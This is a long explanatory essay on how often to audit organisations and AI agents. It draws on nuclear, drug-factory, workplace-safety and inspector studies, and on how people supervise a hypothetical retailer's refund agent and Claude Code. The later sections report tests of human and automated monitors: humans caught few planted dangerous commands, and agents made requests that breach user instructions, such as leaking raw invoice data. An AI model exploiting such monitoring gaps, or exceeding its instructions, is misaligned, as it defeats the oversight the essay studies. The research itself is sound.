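In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which is added to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

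GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

Throughout those years the NRC considered the plant a good performer. After the agency introduced colour-coded ratings in April 2000, Davis-Besse received only green, the best colour. GAO concluded that the plant's reputation led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The hours were also low because the agency was slow to fill a post, which left the plant with one resident inspector instead of two for about a year, and because three other plants in the region were in long shutdowns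 that needed attention. But Davis-Besse received fewer hours than the regional average in eight of the nine years from 1993 to 2001.

Other checks weakened around the same time. After a loss of backup cooling water in 1985, the plant had set up an independent group of engineers to review safety. It disbanded the group in 2000 and gave the work to its quality assurance department. In 1999 the NRC closed the office that analysed operating experience from all plants and divided its duties among other offices. The agency also had an optional procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid corrosion. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the NRC cancelled it in 2001 for lack of use.

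Meanwhile, the warnings accumulated:

| Period | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1998 to May 2001 | Boric acid clogged air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning before | Staff cleaned them 28 times and came to treat this as routine maintenance |
| 1999 | Fine rust collected on the filters of radiation monitors | Staff installed extra air filters but did not find the source |
| 1999 | After a repair, leakage stayed at about three times its old level | NRC inspectors called the repair effective, since leakage was below the legal limit |
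| April 2000 | Photographs showed red-brown deposits on the reactor lid | Staff removed some of them, and a company newsletter reported that the lid was clean |
| 2001 | Other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles | The NRC asked for an inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to wait until February 2002 |

This case shows all the processes that researchers describe. For more than ten years, FirstEnergy, the owner, had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost. Cleaning the coolers became normal. After boric acid damaged a valve in 1998, the company taught its technical staff that red-brown deposits are a sign of corroding steel, and tested them on it. But some of the people who later tried to clean the lid had missed the course, and others had taken it without understanding this point.

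The company's own auditors made matters worse by praising the cleaning of the lid in 2000 after reading only a written report. They had not watched the work, looked at the lid or seen the videotape, which showed large deposits still in place. The retailer's internal auditors would make the same mistake if they confirmed that staff had reviewed large refunds by reading the review log instead of looking at some of the refunds.

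The legal limit on leakage was also falsely reassuring. It allowed one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, but FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the cavity was 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that. A limit suitable for one danger can be far too loose for another. Similarly, a retailer that investigates only when wrong refunds exceed 1 per cent could miss a small daily fraud.

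### Whether more inspections would have found the corrosion

Extra inspection hours might not have been enough. The resident inspectors knew about the leakage, rust and deposits, but none of the inspectors the NRC task force interviewed had training in boric acid corrosion. They assumed that the company understood the causes and would deal with them. GAO also doubted that inspectors would have followed up on the signs even if every post had been filled, because a large plant produces several hundred problem reports a month.

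The task force was more hopeful about inspections of how the plant found and fixed its own problems, and thought an earlier one might have exposed the plant's failure to trace the leaks. The NRC had gone about two and a half years without one. The 2026 changes set the normal gap between these inspections at three years. The NRC also never returned to check that the company had made the improvements it promised after the valve damage.

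These findings support deeper audits at least as much as more frequent ones. The retailer's auditor would need to know how agents fail, connect separate clues, and check that earlier repairs had worked. In a letter to GAO, NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the GAO report did not give a balanced view of the agency's actions, but the agency's own task force had already concluded that the damage was preventable.

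### Returning trust after a failure

The NRC let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, after a two-year shutdown that cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. As one condition, the NRC required five years of annual independent assessments of the plant's safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that put safety ahead of production. Ordinary inspections had not measured safety culture directly, which was one reason the NRC had missed its decline.

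The five-year limit is a compromise. Requiring the assessments forever would be unfair to a plant that had really changed, but if Haunschild and colleagues are right, the assessments could end just as people begin to forget. A regulator could reduce this risk by ending them only when results justify it, instead of on a fixed date.

A regulator can withdraw authority it has delegated to a company and later return only part of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. In 2019, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new aircraft of that type. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it gave back part of this authority, with Boeing and the agency's inspectors issuing certificates in alternate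 weeks.

Alternating lets a regulator compare the two sets of results while still doing half the work. An auditor could do the same before relaxing its checks on the retailer, by running the agent's tests one month and letting the retailer run them the next. If the retailer's months always looked better, the auditor would have a reason to keep control of the tests.

### Measuring decay without waiting for an accident

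Drug factories provide better evidence of how common decay is, because researchers did not choose them for having had accidents. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) uses years of FDA inspection records from the worldwide drug industry to study whether factories keep following the routines that protect product quality. It reports that the tendency to stop following them is widespread, and that inspections halt the decay. According to the Carlson School, where Siemsen worked, an inspection renewed attention to the routines, but quality performance then tended to fall again. The University of Illinois adds that this happened despite strict regulation of the industry.

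The study measured whether factories followed routines, not whether patients were harmed. Still, it gives the retailer's auditor a reason to keep visiting even when visits find no faults, because the visits themselves may keep staff careful. The results are closer to those from US fuel tanks than to those from manufacturing plants, where violations rose only slowly between visits.

Factories also differed a great deal in how much their routines weakened. This is the best support for the retailer's case in this group of studies, because an auditor who could identify the factories whose routines weaken slowly could safely visit them less often. But a clean result shows only how good a factory's routines are now. To learn how fast they will weaken, the auditor would need results from several intervals of different lengths. Four quarterly audits can't show how the retailer would behave during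 a year without an audit.

Decay also changes the calculation of the best interval between audits, which assumed that failures are equally likely however long ago the last audit was. Suppose instead that lapses occur at a rate λ₀ just after an audit, and that this rate rises by g for each day that passes. With c as the cost of an audit, h as the daily harm from a lapse and T as the interval, the total daily cost becomes:

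c/T + λ₀hT/2 + ghT²/6

The new term grows with the square of the interval, so decay matters little unless audits are rare. The mature retailer from the earlier example checks each provider update separately and has 0.35 lapses a year. Suppose that without audits its rate would climb back over 12 months to 1.4 a year, the rate of an ordinary retailer. This decay shortens the best audit interval only from 72 days to about 62, but with yearly audits it doubles the expected harm, from about $1.3 million to $2.6 million a year. Before agreeing to yearly audits, the auditor therefore needs to know whether the retailer's good habits would last without quarterly audits.

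### How much accident reports can prove

Because investigators start from failures, their reports can't show how often weakened safety practice leads to a serious accident. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of organizations about to have a serious accident have overdue repairs and overworked staff, but so do 60 per cent of the others. If 1 per cent of all organizations have such an accident in a given year, finding these signs in an organization raises its estimated risk only from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. An investigator who found them after an accident would probably call them causes, even though most organizations with the same signs had no accident.

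All six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer also had cracked nozzles and leaks, so cracks alone can't explain why Davis-Besse developed such a large cavity. The years of unexplained acid and rust at the plant are therefore more important. The comparison doesn't show that the plant's good ratings caused the damage, since nobody has compared Davis-Besse with similar plants that had poor ratings and more inspections.

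Hindsight can also distort what investigators report. The presidential commission on Challenger stated that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design unacceptable in a 1977 memo, suggesting that the danger had been obvious for nine years. But the memo Vaughan found listed several possible designs and called "no change" unacceptable. Ray later joined a team that carried out those changes, and before the final launch he agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

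From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley studied organizations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits such organizations share. Staff treat small errors as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. They prepare to recover from failures, and in an emergency the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank.

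This research gives reason to doubt that decay is inevitable, but it has the opposite selection problem. Researchers chose organizations because they had done well, so the research doesn't show how many others had the same habits and failed. Some of the organizations may also have stayed safe partly because outsiders kept checking them.

If the retailer really has these habits, they are a better argument for fewer audits than its four clean results. Its managers' opinion would not be enough to show that it does, since managers at Davis-Besse believed until 2002 that their system for correcting problems worked well. The auditor could ask for the small errors staff reported in the past month and trace what happened to each. A record of many minor problems, with evidence that they were fixed, would be more reassuring than an empty one.

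## Whether maturity ratings predict safe performance

Tracing dozens of small errors at the retailer could take an auditor days. A maturity rating is quicker to use because someone else has already reduced the organization's safety programme to a level, certificate or grade. But a rating can justify a longer interval between audits only if organizations that score well later have fewer serious failures. Researchers have tested this much more thoroughly for workplace safety than for AI.

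### How assessors score maturity

A staged maturity model sorts organizations into levels, from ad hoc practice, where people improvise, to optimized practice, where the organization measures its own processes and keeps improving them. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes a way to govern companies' AI agents, describes one model with five levels and twelve areas of governance. It points out that such models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organization has adopted them. The retailer could therefore move up a level by writing a refund policy for every department, even if the policy sets the refund limit too high.

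Other ratings use different evidence:

| Type of rating | Main evidence | What the retailer's rating might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Staged maturity model | Documents and managers' answers | It has a written policy for reviewing large refunds |
| Management-system certificate | Documents, interviews and procedures that auditors check | Staff could show an auditor how they review refunds |
| Safety-climate survey | Employees' answers | Staff think managers care about wrong refunds |
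| AI safety index | Public documents, companies' answers, some test results and experts' judgement | Experts approve of what it has published |

None of these relies mainly on outcomes, such as how much money the agent wrongly paid out.

### Whether certified workplaces have fewer injuries

OHSAS 18001 and its successor, ISO 45001, are widely used standards for managing workplace safety. Like the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, they require certain processes, not a particular level of performance. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, compared certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. According to the certification company BSI, their sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces.

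Researchers found that workplaces seeking certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification itself, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent.

The Canadian province of Alberta runs a voluntary scheme that certifies employers that pass a safety audit. In *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018) studied 14,377 certified firms. Between 2001 and 2015, certification reduced injuries that kept people off work by 14 per cent, but all disabling injuries by only 3 per cent. The second figure includes injured people who stayed at work on lighter duties, so some certified firms may have become better at keeping injured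 people at work instead of preventing injuries. Measuring only time off work would therefore have overstated the improvement in safety.

*Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (Institute for Work & Health, 2016) reports a benefit of similar size in British Columbia, where certified firms had 12 to 17 per cent lower rates of serious injuries. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 firms in an Ontario scheme for four years and found limited evidence of an overall reduction in injuries. Injuries fell in manufacturing and at larger firms, but not noticeably in healthcare, in construction or at smaller firms.

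Accredia's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024) reports a larger difference in Italy, with an accident rate 22.6 per cent lower at companies certified to ISO 45001 and up to 40.9 per cent lower at those in the chemical industry. The study covered about 26,000 certified companies, but Accredia has an interest in the result because it accredits the organizations that issue these certificates.

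The Alberta study also tested audit scores, which are closer to a maturity rating than a simple pass is. Among certified firms overall, those with lower scores had more injuries. But for businesses with fewer than about ten employees, which used a simpler audit, neither the certificate nor the score was related to injuries. Almost half of these small-employer audits gave a perfect score, so the scores are not much help in choosing which of these businesses to audit less.

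Certification had its largest effect in manufacturing, where injuries that kept people off work fell by 25 per cent. McLeod and colleagues suggest that working conditions there are relatively stable, so what auditors see may be closer to what happens during the rest of the year. This is a reason for caution about AI agents, whose models and instructions change often. However, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified US manufacturers and found greater safety gains at firms with more complex operations, where a problem in one step could spread quickly to others, as it often can in an AI agent's work.

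Among the Alberta firms certified longest, certification reduced injuries causing time off work by 12 per cent in the first three years and by 27 per cent in years 13 to 15. This gives the retailer some reason to treat a long record differently from a new certificate. However, the scheme also worked better for firms that joined in later years, so time since certification does not explain all of the improvement.

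### Whether a good safety climate comes before fewer injuries

A workplace's safety climate is its employees' shared view of how much it prioritizes safety. A typical survey question is whether managers stay strict about safety when work falls behind schedule. Even when the documents look perfect, employees may know that people ignore a rule.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies. Across 13 samples with 421 work groups, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39. A correlation of −1 would mean that injuries always fell in step with a better climate, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Among 27,639 people, individuals' own views of safety were much more weakly correlated with accidents and injuries, at −0.14.

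Most of those studies measured climate and injuries at about the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by whether the climate survey or the injuries came first. Organizational climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, based on 11 results, and injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate, based on 10 results. Climate therefore helps predict injuries, but injuries also change how people see their workplace. The two correlations are too close, and the studies too few, to show which effect is stronger.

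If the retailer's staff have not seen a serious incident for a year, they may rate its safety highly because of good luck as well as good practice. An auditor who counted both the clean record and the staff survey as evidence would partly be counting the record twice.

A correlation of −0.24 is also modest. If both measures follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 58 per cent of groups with an above-average climate would have fewer injuries than the typical group, compared with 50 per cent if climate did not predict injuries. Employees' opinion of how committed managers were to safety predicted later injuries somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.30. Their opinion of safety procedures had no clear relationship with them, though only four studies measured this. An auditor could learn more by asking the retailer's staff what managers do when the refund queue grows than by asking whether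 the procedures are good.

### How long a survey remains useful

Bergman, Payne and colleagues, in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, tested how quickly a survey goes out of date. They used survey answers from 7,467 employees at 42 sites of a chemical company and records of more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before and the two years after the survey. They measured how much of the difference in incident rates between sites the survey answers explained, after adjusting for factors such as how hazardous each site's work was.

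The survey explained about 11 per cent of the variation in more serious incidents, such as broken bones or damage costing at least $10,000, over the following month. That fell to about 5 per cent over the first three months and less than 1 per cent over the first seven. Bergman and colleagues concluded that the survey stopped predicting these incidents after three months, and recommended surveying staff at least quarterly. The exact cut-off is uncertain because the study covered only 42 sites, but Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods.

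These results weaken the case for the retailer's request, because a survey that loses most of its value within three months could support the present interval between audits but not a yearly one.

### Three ways a good rating can mislead

The US study of OHSAS 18001 found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certificates. A manager who credited certification with the whole difference in safety between certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore overestimate its effect. The certificate may still be useful to an auditor, who only needs to know which organizations are safer.

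Rewarding certification may change who applies. If certified retailers need only one audit a year, careless retailers have a new reason to get certified, and the certificate may no longer distinguish them from careful ones. In Alberta, certified firms could get up to 20 per cent off their workers' compensation premiums, and certification was still associated with fewer injuries at larger firms. But to get the discount, firms also had to bring their claim costs below a target. The retailer's auditor could similarly require both a certificate and a low rate of wrong refunds, which the auditor would measure independently.

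Ratings also mislead when an organization has good policies but does not follow them, which researchers call decoupling. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An AI agent can add a second gap between policy and practice, since it may not follow its written instructions even when the staff follow theirs.

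A third problem arises when assessors use frequent minor events to predict rare severe ones. The chemical company's survey helped predict minor incidents for two years, long after it had stopped predicting more serious ones. The most serious incidents, including deaths, were too rare to analyse. In British Columbia, by contrast, certified firms had fewer serious injuries but no fewer minor claims. Minor events can therefore make the risk of severe ones look lower or higher than it is.

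Minor events predict severe ones least well when the two have different causes. A retailer's agent may make fewer $20 mistakes because someone improved its product list, but that won't stop an attacker from tricking it into revealing customers' addresses. Testers should not attack the agent less often because it scores well on everyday accuracy.

### What ratings of AI organizations measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They based the grades on public documents, test results and companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

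The index includes some evidence of how models perform, but it is not designed to predict incidents. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a company can raise its score by being more open without making its models safer. Openness still has value because outsiders need information to find problems. The index describes stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Four of the highest-ranked developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary safety system beginning to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

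Some grades also changed quickly. On a scale where an A is worth 4, xAI scored 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and 0.65 in the edition seven months later. DeepSeek fell from 1.02 to 0.47, Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, and Anthropic barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66. The number of indicators rose from 35 to 37 between the two editions, so some of these changes may reflect the change in method. Even so, an auditor who chose yearly audits based on the December grades would have been relying on some badly outdated grades by July.

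The retailer's auditor can use developer ratings only to assess the company behind the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers organizations more generally, found that more of them were adopting responsible-AI policies, but that responsible-AI infrastructure was not keeping pace with deployment.

### Whether anyone has tested AI ratings against incidents

A brief search found no study that scored organizations' AI governance and compared the scores with later incidents. The available evidence that maturity ratings predict safe performance comes mostly from simulations. *The CASE Framework* cites simulation evidence that organizations at higher levels of one maturity model have fewer risk incidents. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) models the risks of employees using their own AI tools at work. It relies on fixed values that its authors chose, and describes its model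 as "directional and parameterized rather than empirical".

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates the weakness of such tests. It simulated healthcare organizations under three approaches to governing AI agents, with 1,000 runs each. Organizations using the paper's proposed approach reached the second maturity level in about a fifth of runs. Organizations using the other two could never reach it, because those approaches lacked controls that the scoring required. The simulation shows that the scoring rules distinguish the approaches, but not that organizations with higher scores do less harm.

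*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 public AI incidents and found that more than 93 per cent lacked basic governance elements such as monitoring and response plans. Because the study included only incidents, it cannot show whether organizations without incidents had these elements more often.

A proper test would score many organizations on the same date, then count their incidents over the following year using the same method. If 1 per cent of ordinary organizations have a serious AI incident each year and well-rated ones have half that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 organizations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An index of nine developers is too small for such a test, though researchers could learn something sooner by counting less serious failures. They would also need a shared definition of an incident, but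 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that definitions, monitoring and reporting all differ across the field.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

Even when organizations define incidents the same way, the number they report depends on how thoroughly each one looks for them. Suppose one retailer's agent makes 100 serious errors a year and staff catch 80 per cent of them, while another's makes 200 and staff catch 20 per cent. The first retailer reports 80 errors and the second reports 40, so the safer agent appears to make twice as many errors.

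Public databases have the same weakness. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* warns that its data probably leave out many incidents that organizations found and fixed themselves. Organizations had internally detected only 24 of its 480 incidents. Under-reporting is common outside AI too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported.

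The chemical company's records show that a rise in reports is hard to interpret. The company encouraged sites to report "learning events", such as a leaking pipe, but did not require them to. In the second year after the survey, the monthly rate of these reports averaged about 2.7 times its level in the year before the survey, while the rate of more serious incidents was about 43 per cent lower. This is consistent with people getting better at noticing problems early, though changes in production or equipment could also explain it. But sites with more learning-event reports also tended to have more of the serious incidents and, in the earlier data, a worse safety climate afterwards. A rise in one organization's reports may therefore be a good sign even when having more reports than another organization is not.

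An auditor can plant errors to measure how many staff catch, separately from how many occur. If the auditor slips 50 improper refunds into the retailer's review queue and staff catch 40, their detection rate is about 80 per cent. Dividing the number of real errors they report by 0.8 then gives a rough estimate of the true total. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Planting errors also removes the incentive to look less hard, because the estimate adjusts for the detection rate, so a retailer that reports more errors because it looks harder no longer seems less safe.

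### How much a rating can lengthen the interval

The square-root formula for the best audit interval can turn these findings into a rough limit. Suppose quarterly audits, or one every 91 days, were right for an uncertified retailer, and that a certificate indicated as large a reduction in the retailer's failures as it did in workplace injuries:

| Evidence | Reduction in failures | Best interval |
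|---|---|---|
| Alberta, all disabling injuries | 3% | 92 days |
| Alberta, injuries causing time off work | 14% | 98 days |
| United States, all injuries and illnesses | 20% | 102 days |
| Italy, all industries | 22.6% | 103 days |
| Italy, chemical industry | 40.9% | 118 days |
| Reduction needed to justify yearly audits | about 94% | 364 days |

Even the largest of these effects would add less than a month to the best interval between audits. The US figure excludes the selection effect, so the full difference between certified and uncertified workplaces was larger than 20 per cent. That difference would have to be far larger to justify yearly audits. Provider updates would reduce the benefit. If they cause 30 per cent of failures, as in the earlier example, and the certificate indicates 20 per cent fewer lapses by the retailer, the best interval is about 98 days instead of 102.

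Injuries are only a rough stand-in for an agent's failures, and AI maturity ratings might predict those failures better or worse than workplace ratings predict injuries. Until someone tests the AI ratings, an auditor could reasonably wait an extra week or two between reviews of the retailer's management after a good rating, but should not have testers check the agent less often.

A bad rating should carry more weight than a good one, because organizations have strong reasons to inflate their scores and almost none to lower them. A retailer that scores badly despite trying to impress its assessors probably does have a problem, so the auditor should visit it sooner.

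## How people supervise systems they have come to trust

An employee still has to read the retailer's large refunds before the agent pays them, whatever rating the retailer earns. The employee may read less closely if the agent has rarely been wrong, so a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise well. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, first with radar operators and later with pilots.

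### Why attention fades

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

Automation complacency instead arises because the person expects the machine to deal with any problem. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what became the classic experiment on it. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers warned them that the computer would miss some faults, which they would have to notice and fix themselves within ten seconds.

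Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9.

The groups did about equally well in the first block, then diverged. People whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, far more than people whose computer was consistent. Later summaries of this research give averages of about 82 and 33 per cent, respectively. When the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the people used to consistent automation improved but still did worse than the others.

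Surprisingly, people whose computer consistently caught only 9 of the 16 faults did no better than those whose computer caught 14. With six people at each level, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that people may stop checking a system because it is predictable, even if it isn't very good.

In a 1993 paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people detected failures very efficiently when watching gauges was their only task. Complacency therefore depends on what else people have to do. A supervisor who reviews refunds while answering customers' emails is more at risk of complacency than one who only reviews refunds.

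The same research group repeated the result in 1997 with the gauges in the centre of the screen, so looking elsewhere was not the only reason people missed the faults. But critics, notably the psychologist Neville Moray, objected to calling every missed fault complacency. Someone with several tasks should look less often at the one that seldom goes wrong, and will sometimes miss a fault even when dividing their attention sensibly. On this view, a supervisor is complacent only if they check less than the risk justifies. The same reasoning supports longer intervals between audits of reliable organizations. Its weakness in both cases is that someone who rarely checks will be slow to notice that the risk has changed.

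### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting one.

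Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged this finding in 2007 by letting people correct their previous answer. The effect almost disappeared, which suggested that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group then found that with harder images the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. The effect also appears among professionals. In a 2013 study of breast-cancer screening, radiologists missed 30 per cent of cancers in test cases that researchers slipped into their normal work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12 per cent when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

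A better agent can still do less harm overall, even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose the retailer's agent improves from 500 wrong refunds in every 10,000 to 10, while the share its supervisor misses rises from 7 per cent to 30 per cent. The number of wrong refunds that get through still falls from 35 to 3. The retailer should worry more if the remaining errors are much larger than the old ones, or if an update makes the agent worse after its supervisor has stopped expecting errors.

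### Inspectors who return to the same place

Auditors can become less attentive too. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida from a dataset covering 2003 to 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 9.36 violations on average, 27 per cent more than the 7.38 that returning inspectors reported. The number fell sharply on a new inspector's second visit, changed little on later visits, and jumped when another inspector took over.

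To check whether the pattern arose because Florida sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants, Jin and Lee looked at changes of inspector that followed retirements and new hires, which no restaurant could control. They found the same pattern. They also thought restaurants were unlikely to be winning inspectors over, since only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to a fine and inspectors did not set the amount.

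That left two main explanations. Returning inspectors might look less carefully, or restaurants might learn what a particular inspector cares about and neglect the rest. Jin and Lee separated them with a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

log(expected violations) = a × new + s + b × (s − s′) + other factors

"New" is 1 on an inspector's first visit to a restaurant and 0 otherwise. The inspector's usual strictness is s, which Jin and Lee estimated from all of that person's inspections, and s′ is the previous inspector's strictness. If restaurants prepare for the inspector they already know, a stricter replacement should find them unprepared, and b will be positive. The attention effect, a, is the increase on a first visit regardless of how strict the two inspectors are.

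The attention effect was much larger than the effect of restaurants adapting to individual inspectors. After adjusting for differences between restaurants, changes over time and inspectors' differing standards, new inspectors reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than inspectors on a second visit. That accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the 27 per cent gap, and the factors adjusted for account for the rest. Adaptation had little effect. A new inspector who was 65 per cent stricter than the last one found only 1.9 per cent more critical violations than if the restaurant had expected the change. The model showed no such increase for the two less serious types of violation.

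Jin and Lee inferred attention from what remained after accounting for strictness, so their estimate could include other differences between first and later visits. A returning inspector may also have good reason to concentrate on past problems. Still, the result makes the retailer's record weaker evidence if the same auditor carried out all four clean audits. If the same inspectors returned in the workplace inspections that Ko and colleagues studied, it might also explain part of the drop in violations they found between first and second inspections.

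Suppose a new auditor catches 80 per cent of failures and a returning one about 70 per cent, roughly the difference in Florida. By the earlier formula for imperfect audits, the best audit interval for the returning auditor is only about a tenth shorter.

Fatigue and scheduling also affect how many problems inspectors report. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. At that rate, they would cite about 12 per cent fewer in the fifth inspection than in the first. They also cited about 5 per cent fewer when a visit risked making them work late.

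Each extra violation at one business raised the number the inspector cited at the next by 1.5 per cent. An auditor may therefore be slightly more lenient with the retailer after visiting a well-run company than after visiting a badly run one.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how users' supervision of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, changed with experience. Users could approve each action, let the agent act without asking, or interrupt it while it worked. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent, usually under a minute) that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 per cent.

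Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. If Anthropic is right, experienced users have dropped only the checks that achieve little.

The same figures also fit a less favourable explanation, that people who have seen hundreds of good results stop checking, and interrupt more only because an agent that doesn't ask permission gives them no other chance to object. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases), and in another 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval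 may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more guidance, and Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some new users may not yet have changed the setting. Software is also unusually easy to test before release. The retailer can't test a refund this way, and may not get the money back once the agent has paid it.

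To tell complacency from better-targeted supervision, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful and whether users stopped them in time. Interrupting 9 per cent of turns at random would stop only 9 per cent of the harmful ones. Experienced users who target their supervision well should interrupt harmful turns far more often than harmless ones, while users who grow complacent should stop a smaller share of harmful actions as they gain experience. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, because those who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up early. They would also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and, ideally, randomly assign people either to approve each action or to watch and interrupt.

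### A dangerous command among routine ones

In a test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

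An automated check called auto mode blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. People rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent. On this evidence, a person clicking through requests adds very little to a good automated check.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and it benefits when customers let its agent work for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But users show a similar habit in everyday use, approving 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

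The test is strong evidence against relying on frequent approval requests, but weaker evidence about experienced users who watch and interrupt. It didn't measure how many dangerous actions those users would stop.

### Experiments on reviewing agents' work

Other recent experiments found higher detection rates, but people still missed many problems. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. For example, the user might allow the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent would ask to send a file built from the raw invoices. The request looked harmless to anyone who did not know where the file came from.

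Volunteers who saw an ordinary short request approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43 per cent, and those who were also given the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 33 per cent. But the typical decision took 39 seconds with the log instead of 16.

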